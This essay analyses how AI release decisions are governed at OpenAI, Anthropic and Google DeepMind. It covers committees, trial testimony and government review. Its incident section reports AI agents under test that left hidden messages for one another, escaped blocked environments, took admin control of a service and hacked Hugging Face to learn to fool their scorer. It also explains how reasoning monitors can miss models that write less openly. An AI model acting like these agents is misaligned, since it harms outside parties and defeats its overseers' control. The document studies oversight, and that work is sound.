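Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group advises on a release and leadership decides. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or conclude that they are too weak and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI expects the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, is above both the group and leadership and can halt a release.

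Anthropic gives a larger role to one official, its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and has the final say on a new model's risk assessment. Until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, the officer and the chief executive together approved the release of its more dangerous models, then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer is not independent of the company. Jared Kaplan, who took the job in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and would share in the cost of any delay he ordered.

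The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect directors but has no vote on individual releases. Anthropic designed it in 2023 so that it would eventually choose a majority of the board. The trustees could therefore replace directors who ignored a serious risk, but that would take much longer than a launch decision. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

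The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before the general release of any model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. A governance body inside Google must find the argument adequate, but which body decides varies from case to case.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
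|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who assess the risks | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Leadership | Responsible scaling officer, with the chief executive under the pre-2026 policy | A governance body inside Google |
| Who can overrule a release | Safety and Security Committee | The board, whose members the Trust helps elect | No separate body named |
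| Do the rules cover internal use? | Yes, for significant new agents and the most dangerous models | Yes, in its risk assessments | Yes, for large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |

Internal use matters because a company may run a model for months before selling it, and an agent with access to the company's own systems can damage them. OpenAI's framework covers agents that only its staff use, but only if those agents substantially advance what AI can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, welcomes the attention to internal deployment but calls the framework a weak commitment because OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that a safeguard works.

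OpenAI's second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, is weaker than its first in several ways. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compares the two documents. The older one commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the highest level of danger until it has specified suitable safeguards. The newer one has no such rule, makes outside input optional, and applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases to others. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

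But the law treats the two documents differently. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but its stricter promises are in the other document, which is harder to enforce. A company has an incentive to arrange its rules this way, because a regulator can penalize it for breaking any extra promise it puts in the document the law covers.

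### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* recounts. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead without them, the world could end up less safe.

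It is reasonable to argue that if the most careful company stops, the most advanced models will come from less careful ones. But some competitor will nearly always be willing to continue, so the same argument would excuse Anthropic from pausing in almost any situation where the promise mattered. The release board reasons similarly when it accepts a riskier model because it expects a rival to launch something worse. Anthropic also judges for itself how careless its rivals are.

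OpenAI has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

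Anthropic could withdraw its promise without permission from any government. Such promises still have some force, because a company that publicly breaks or drops one invites criticism. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety cited the change in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". But the promise could restrain Anthropic only as long as its leaders and board were willing to keep it.

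### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a somewhat firmer basis. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent board committee. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a launch until its safety concerns were resolved. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it that year.

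In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Under these agreements, OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require the company to reduce risks, even by halting a release. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

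Kolter said at the time that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). But in 2024 OpenAI's board could have abolished the committee on its own, and through the agreements the company has now made commitments about the committee to two state governments. The attorneys general also meet regularly with OpenAI's leaders and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

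It is less clear what the committee's veto covers. The agreements give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security". The *Preparedness Framework*, which predates the restructuring, describes the committee's role only as oversight of leadership's decisions. This suggests that leadership makes the final decision, but the agreements give the committee a way to block it. No public dispute has shown how the framework and the agreements would work together.

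### Kolter's testimony about delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a model, because its proceedings were confidential. The answer came out six months later in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose.

Kolter testified on May 12, 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the company hadn't pushed back when the committee used its authority.

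Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee isn't a formality. He had an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he was under oath and describing events that OpenAI's records could contradict. Not For Private Gain, which criticizes OpenAI's governance on most points, also accepts the testimony as encouraging.

Kolter's testimony leaves out most of what we would need to judge the committee's influence. He didn't identify the models, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare the planned release with the eventual one. We would also need to know how many models the committee reviewed, because two requests in five reviews is a much higher rate than two in 50. The length and purpose of any delay matter too, since two days to finish a report is a much smaller concession than two months to rebuild a safeguard. The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's leaders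 respect the committee, or that it asked only for things they could easily give.

The requests for information may matter more than the two formal delays. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, even an uninformed board can block the worst projects by refusing to proceed without evidence it can check. But the committee has to know which questions to ask, and someone has to bring the model to it.

### Murati's testimony about a skipped review

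Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about a model that was nearly released without going before the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed new models. Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model didn't need the board's review. When lawyers asked her in a video deposition whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No," according to The Verge's report, as reprinted by techyes. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

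The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to a New Yorker investigation cited in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. That places the episode in 2023, before the Safety and Security Committee existed. Musk's lawyer went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra, which covered the trial, describes this as a claim the lawyer still had to prove.

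Murati had reasons both to criticise and to defend Altman. She now runs a competing AI company, and she testified that he had undermined her in her job. But she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony concerns one conversation, and Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers, although a mistake would have had the same effect on the review as a lie.

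Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described a similar gap. She testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's deployment safety board had evaluated it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell didn't think this model posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to establish that people would reliably follow the process. Because a business partner released the model, whether the board could evaluate it first also depended on a company that didn't report to the board.

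Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that the company released ChatGPT without any communication with the board. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. Natasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, said that directors had come to doubt that they could trust what he told them. She thought OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed.

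### Deciding what needs review

Someone who can exempt a model from review may have more influence than the reviewers. Suppose a company plans to release 20 models and updates in a year, two of which are dangerous, and its release board would block both if it reviewed them. If an executive exempts those two, the board reviews the other 18 and approves them all. It has reviewed 90% of the releases and judged every one correctly, but it hasn't stopped either dangerous release. A less capable board that reviewed all 20 and blocked one of the dangerous ones would have done more good.

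The problem wouldn't appear in the board's records. A refusal usually leads to a written reason and an argument with the team that built the model, while an exemption may lead only to a remark that legal has cleared it. Reviewers who never hear of a model have no reason to object. Murati discovered the discrepancy because she took the sensible precaution of asking Kwon, but no one could count on that happening every time.

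This can happen without any executive intending it, because people under pressure to launch will naturally see a borderline update as too minor to review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk as a paid expert, argued that if the review was skipped, as Musk's lawyer claimed, OpenAI's board couldn't accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right for the reason Campbell gave, since a company that skips reviews for safe models has to know in advance which ones are safe.

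OpenAI's current framework partly addresses this problem. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision, so an executive can't settle the matter by citing the legal department. Employees can also report suspected violations and request a summary of the group's recommendations. But the group can only resolve doubts that somebody brings to it. Giving reviewers a list of every planned release, including those that staff consider exempt, would be a fuller remedy.

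### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published that framework on April 15, 2025. Ten days later it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update made the chatbot excessively flattering and agreeable. The chatbot praised bad ideas and could reinforce users' doubts, anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

In a public account of the mistake, OpenAI said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so they had no measurements to support their impression. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

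The *Preparedness Framework* would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update. It covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability, and it concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This update made GPT-4o more agreeable without making it much more capable. The same version of the framework had also moved persuasion risks to other policies. OpenAI could therefore fully follow its most formal safety rules and still release the update, which it withdrew within days.

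The testers had noticed a problem but had no power to hold back the release. The committee has that power, but it depends on others to notice problems. OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements look good. Kolter has also described his committee's remit as including AI's effects on people's mental health, a broader remit than the framework's.

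### Two delays of Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical, the top danger level in its *Preparedness Framework*, for cybersecurity. It expanded its testing, slowed the model's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios suggested this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing development of one of its own models over such concerns.

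Later that month, OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Two days later, it released Astra to business users in a vetted programme.

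Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level but hadn't done so. Not For Private Gain therefore argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards at the moment it needed them. However, OpenAI did describe stronger protections for Astra before the launch, and one could read the rule as requiring only that. OpenAI has a lot of discretion under a rule that it wrote, interprets and can revise, even when it sincerely tries to comply.

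The delay still had some effect, as OpenAI strengthened its security and monitoring before the launch. Altman acknowledged that the release had taken longer than he had hoped. Unlike Kolter's two unnamed models, Astra is a public example of a model that was released with more protection after a delay.

The second delay concerned a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back on September 28 after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

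The timing makes the company's motives harder to judge. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially valuable. But executives were due at the White House that day to discuss AI safety, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, so the announcement also helped OpenAI's reputation. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

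Staff concerns prevailed in this case, unlike those of the GPT-4o testers. The researchers in 2026 were worried about a specific fault that had already caused public embarrassment, whereas the testers in 2025 had little more than a feeling, so the outcome doesn't show that unease alone can now stop a launch at OpenAI. Neither Axios nor the Associated Press credits the Safety and Security Committee with either delay. The committee may have been involved, but the public evidence suggests that OpenAI's management and researchers made these decisions.

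On the day of the second delay, OpenAI also proposed an earlier checkpoint. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A review at that stage could catch a dangerous agent before staff start using it, which a release decision can't do. The guidelines were early and OpenAI expected them to change. It was still working on a framework to formalize them. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

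### A part-time committee with shared directors

Critics of the Safety and Security Committee mainly object that it lacks staff and independence. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to give out grants. The 2025 agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

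Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to The Verge's trial coverage, as reprinted by techyes. The committee can ask them questions, but they work for the company whose releases it reviews. If their managers overlooked a risk or preferred not to raise it, the committee would have few ways to find out. It isn't known, for example, whether anyone told the committee about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models before some of them hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

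The company can also reorganise the people the committee relies on. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which works on the company's framework for severe risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, the company's management decides how many people produce the evidence that the committee reads.

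Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics some support at the trial. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety, and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety, but the question was about research, so his answer doesn't prove that he disregards the committee.

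The complaint about independence concerns the directors' other roles. When the agreements took effect, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including the other three members of his committee. A director who has just approved the company's business plan may hesitate to block a product that the plan depends on. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. If the committee's members want the same things as the board, the committee may be what Tsebelis calls an absorbed veto player, one that adds no constraint.

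Shared membership has some advantages. Directors who attend company meetings learn about products early, and the company's leaders may take a request more seriously from someone they know. These directors also have a legal duty to consider only the mission, but it is difficult to enforce because a director influenced by revenue can usually describe the same decision in terms of the mission. The nonprofit also has a financial interest, since its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion.

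The two delays are good evidence that the committee has some power, even with the part-time members and overlapping boards that its critics complain about. They are much weaker evidence that it can find problems management hasn't noticed or disclosed, which is where a lack of staff would hurt most. The critics' case is therefore stronger on staffing than on shared directors. Publishing the committee's decisions after, say, a year would help settle both questions without exposing current products.

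### Paul Christiano joins

Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, is unlikely to be lenient. He helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback at OpenAI, left in 2021, and later founded an AI alignment research centre. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4% risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% risk within three years. He adds that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

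Christiano, like Kolter, can recognise what is missing from a safety evaluation, which should make the committee less dependent on the company's explanations. In the bargaining game, his ideal release is probably smaller than that of most directors, which could make the committee's threats to delay more credible. But he is only one member, and the committee would still need staff to run its own tests.

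The appointment may also help OpenAI meet a requirement in the agreements to name, by late October 2026, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano joined that board, so he would qualify as long as he stays off the company's. He described his decision as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and urged outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which the committee's confidentiality makes difficult.

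### What governments can do before and after a release

The US government examined Astra before its release and asked for no changes, according to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out that this was not an approval. An executive order from June 2026 lets developers give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance clearance. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models the process covers.

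The review can still be useful. Government testers may know about threats that a company doesn't, and the company would find it hard to explain launching a model despite their warning. But like the deployment safety board, the agencies don't control what reaches them, because developers choose which models to show them.

Officials also have influence that the order doesn't describe. In June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, with access approved one customer at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Such requests can work faster than a formal process, but outsiders can't check the evidence behind them or appeal them.

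The European Union has firmer legal powers, but they took effect later. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models if a company's documentation is inadequate or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert. It can demand access to a model through an interface or to the model's source code. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a company that fails to comply.

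These powers apply only once a model is on the market. Like the US order against Fable, they work best on a model that runs only on servers the company controls. They offer much less protection against danger from an agent the company uses only internally.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would apply earlier. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and giving the government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

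The proposal answers the argument Anthropic gave in February for dropping its own promise, which was that a pause by one company is dangerous if its rivals continue. A government could stop all of them, at least within its borders. The proposal would also create the first formal veto in the United States that a laboratory's leaders couldn't overrule and that applied before a model was finished.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. People who make this objection usually argue that large companies ask for rules they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, then use their expertise to influence the regulator. Anthropic would be well placed to do both, because it already has the staff to write risk assessments and its researchers would know more about frontier training than most officials.

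On the other hand, the power to block releases would also apply to Anthropic, which had lost nearly three weeks of Fable sales to a government order in June. Limiting the law to developers of the most powerful models would spare most small companies. The risk that companies capture the regulator depends more on where it gets its evidence. Evaluators working inside a laboratory could see risks that the company would prefer not to report, but they might come to depend on its staff for access and explanations. An agency without its own testers would have to rely on companies with a stake in its decision, as officials did when Amazon told them about Fable's jailbreak.

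## Incidents in which a safeguard existed and harm was not stopped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was used only for internal research at OpenAI, so a board that reviews releases could not have stopped it. OpenAI also had monitoring software, staff on call and the power to halt the tests. In the two weeks before the break-in, its staff investigated two alerts about the agents, but each time the testing continued or resumed.

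A safeguard can fail to prevent harm in three ways. In a failure of coverage, the dangerous activity never reaches the safeguard. In a failure of interpretation, a person or program detects the activity but underestimates how serious it is. In a failure of authority, someone recognises the danger but lacks the power to act, or nobody knows whose decision it is. Each failure needs a different remedy. More monitoring, for example, won't help staff who misread the alerts they already get.

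### Two alerts and a restart

During training in May, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart started leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service. Some also reached the internet from environments where OpenAI had blocked access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the company didn't yet understand what they meant for its ability to contain the agents.

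On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".

The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which crashed late on July 4. The next day, responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. Within about a day the agents were back on the internet, and by the evening of July 8 they had a new message board.

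AI agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, another alert, about agents inside OpenAI's network, led OpenAI staff to stolen credentials. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that these matched the ones it had lost. OpenAI's monitoring helped identify the culprit, but only a week after the attack and after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

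Most of the agents on the message board had tasks they couldn't solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored them. The agents believed this program would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack gained them nothing. The repair in early July had closed some of the agents' routes to the internet, but they still had a reason to look for new ones.

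### What failed at each point

The clearest failure was that OpenAI's monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The monitors already covered many of its most advanced training runs and most use of coding agents by its staff.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers that block hacking, since they would have spoiled its measurement of how well the models could hack. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that doesn't block anything. When OpenAI later tested Astra on some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, it left the safeguards on in an observation-only mode. It could presumably have done something similar in July.

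Poor coverage can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. On July 5, the leaders in charge of the response still did not know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier. They treated the incident as a break-in and closed the holes. That may be enough against an outside attacker who gives up and goes elsewhere, but here the same models went back to the same impossible tasks.

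These decisions look worse in hindsight than they would have at the time. The advice of June 27 is understandable, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, and the on-call staff may have seen many similar alerts turn out to be harmless. The restart on July 7 is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a service outside their assigned task.

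There is less evidence of a failure of authority. OpenAI doesn't describe anyone who asked for a stop and was refused, or identify who received the advice on June 27 or who approved the restart. But it has since promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests the old rules weren't fully clear.

A safeguard stops harm only if monitors cover the dangerous episode, staff recognise the danger, and someone stops it in time, so the success rates of these three steps multiply. In a hypothetical company, monitors cover 60% of dangerous episodes, staff recognise half of those as dangerous, and someone stops 90% of the recognised ones in time. The company then stops 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27% of dangerous episodes. Monitoring every episode would raise that to 45%, and recognising every monitored episode would raise it to 54%, but giving staff enough authority to stop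 every recognised episode in time would raise it only to 30%. A company that improves only its coverage may therefore stop fewer episodes than it expects.

### The model's fault or the company's

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* treats the incident as a warning about one way people could lose control of AI. The brief comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-created body of 40 experts. It finds that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones, and it doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio identified three conditions that came together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

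In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel discusses a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure of the model. They worry that this makes a company's conduct look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from the company's legal liability.

Their objection is partly fair, since people decided to continue on June 27 and to restart on July 7. But the panel addressed this in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The model's conduct also mattered. OpenAI's investigation found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone, and that such probing became more common during one training run. Better-trained agents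 might not have looked for another way out on July 8, though they wouldn't have had the chance if the company had kept the tests closed.

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But their remit covered what the agents did, not how OpenAI responded, and they didn't see the company's technical report before publication. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only July 7 to July 13. That period starts on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the two earlier alerts.

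The EU's AI Act may not fill this gap. It requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty begins when a model goes on the market, which the main model in this incident never did. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved, so the duty might still cover part of the incident.

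### Whether the safeguards in OpenAI's products would have worked

In September, OpenAI wrote that it believed its production safeguards, which protect its public products, "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident". The evidence comes from tests it ran after the incident.

| What OpenAI tested | Result | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests | They would have flagged high-risk answers in ExploitGym | Whether they could tell the break-in from the assigned task, which was also hacking |
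| How often a model attacks systems outside its task | With Codex's standard software and instructions, the rate can fall below 1% of the original | How agents would behave over several days while in contact with one another |
| Automatic review of recorded actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested | What the agents would have done after a block |

OpenAI calls the results in the last two rows preliminary. They suggest that its products are much safer than the test set-up was, which is plausible and useful to customers. They don't establish that the safeguards would have prevented the incident, because a recorded agent can't respond when a reviewer flags it, whereas the agents in the incident kept looking for other routes. If participation had fallen to 1%, about seven agents would still have joined the attack instead of 700. Seven might have failed,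 because the attack depended on cooperation, but a replay can't show whether they would have.

Turning on the blocking classifiers would also have blocked much of the hacking that the test was meant to measure. OpenAI could have prevented the incident this way only by giving up the test in its existing form. Companies will continue to run such tests, so they need safeguards that work while these classifiers are off.

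OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff had already received alerts 14 days and six days before the breach. A page on July 9 or 10 would have helped only if they had responded to it differently than they had to those alerts.

In June, the test kept running unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody answers the page, and it requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

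A half-hour response would have been fast enough in July, because the agents needed several days to get from their new message board to Hugging Face. The rule still depends on a monitor classing the activity as severe, which the responders in June did not do. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used it or tested it in front of independent observers, so they would also want to know whether anyone has done either with this power.

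### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three cases in which a model had accessed or interacted with a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm. Two of the three organisations didn't know about the access until Anthropic told them.

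The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. These models mistook real systems for part of the exercise, whereas many of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. Anthropic's staff also had no alert to misread, and the containment they relied on was not in place.

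The search had also missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

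This is fairly good evidence that such incidents were rare at Anthropic. It isn't conclusive, because finding four known cases doesn't show how many unknown ones the search would miss. A Claude model reviewing other Claude models may also share some of their blind spots, and a scan for internet access wouldn't detect harm done entirely inside Anthropic's network.

The rate fell from one incident in 47,000 transcripts (three in 141,000) to about one in 120 million (four in 481 million). Most of the additional transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, so the lower rate doesn't mean that hacking tests are safer than they first appeared. Most published incidents have no total from which to calculate a rate.

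Incident reports also over-represent failures. A company has to explain itself when its agents break into another firm, but it has little reason to report that a monitor paused an agent and no harm followed. Even in the Hugging Face incident, most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the message board, and a few that did refused to take part in the attack. Readers can learn from these reports how safeguards fail, but they can't calculate how often this happens. Failures that nobody has noticed are also missing, as Anthropic's January incident was until August.

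### The Tumbler Ridge account

Even when detection works, people may still face a hard decision about how to respond. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police.

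OpenAI banned the account but didn't contact the police until after the attack. Its rule at the time was to refer a user only if there was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company's leaders decided that the conversations didn't meet that standard.

The monitoring had covered the account, and at least some employees thought the conversations were alarming enough to report to the police. Whether the company reported them depended on a threshold and on who had the authority to apply it. Those employees could argue for a report, but they couldn't make the decision.

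The ban also shows the limits of a veto layer. It stopped the attacker from using that account, but it couldn't prevent the attacker from using a gun, and it didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI later disclosed that the attacker had a second account, which it found only after the police had named the attacker.

It is uncertain whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting eight months later. The police already knew of the attacker from earlier visits to the family home over mental health concerns, and they might have found no grounds to do more. But a warning would have let them combine OpenAI's information with their own.

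OpenAI had reason to be cautious about reporting users to the police. Many people write about violence because they are angry, ill or working on a novel. If one in 1,000 such users were planning an attack, reporting them all would send the police to 999 people who weren't for each one who was. Some of those visits would be frightening, and people in distress might stop confiding in a chatbot or look for one that doesn't report them.

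OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring cases to the police. In a letter to the Canadian government in late February, it said it could now refer a case even if the user hadn't discussed a target, a method and a time. It said it would have referred the account under the new rules. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The new threshold will probably bring more warnings and more false alarms, and OpenAI still decides which cases the police hear about.

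### How a monitor depends on the model it watches

OpenAI found that its current monitors would have caught the agents in July, but this finding depends partly on how openly those agents wrote. Their reasoning explicitly described their attempts to deceive the scoring program. A monitor that reads reasoning gets much of its evidence from the model it checks, so it may do worse with a model that writes down less.

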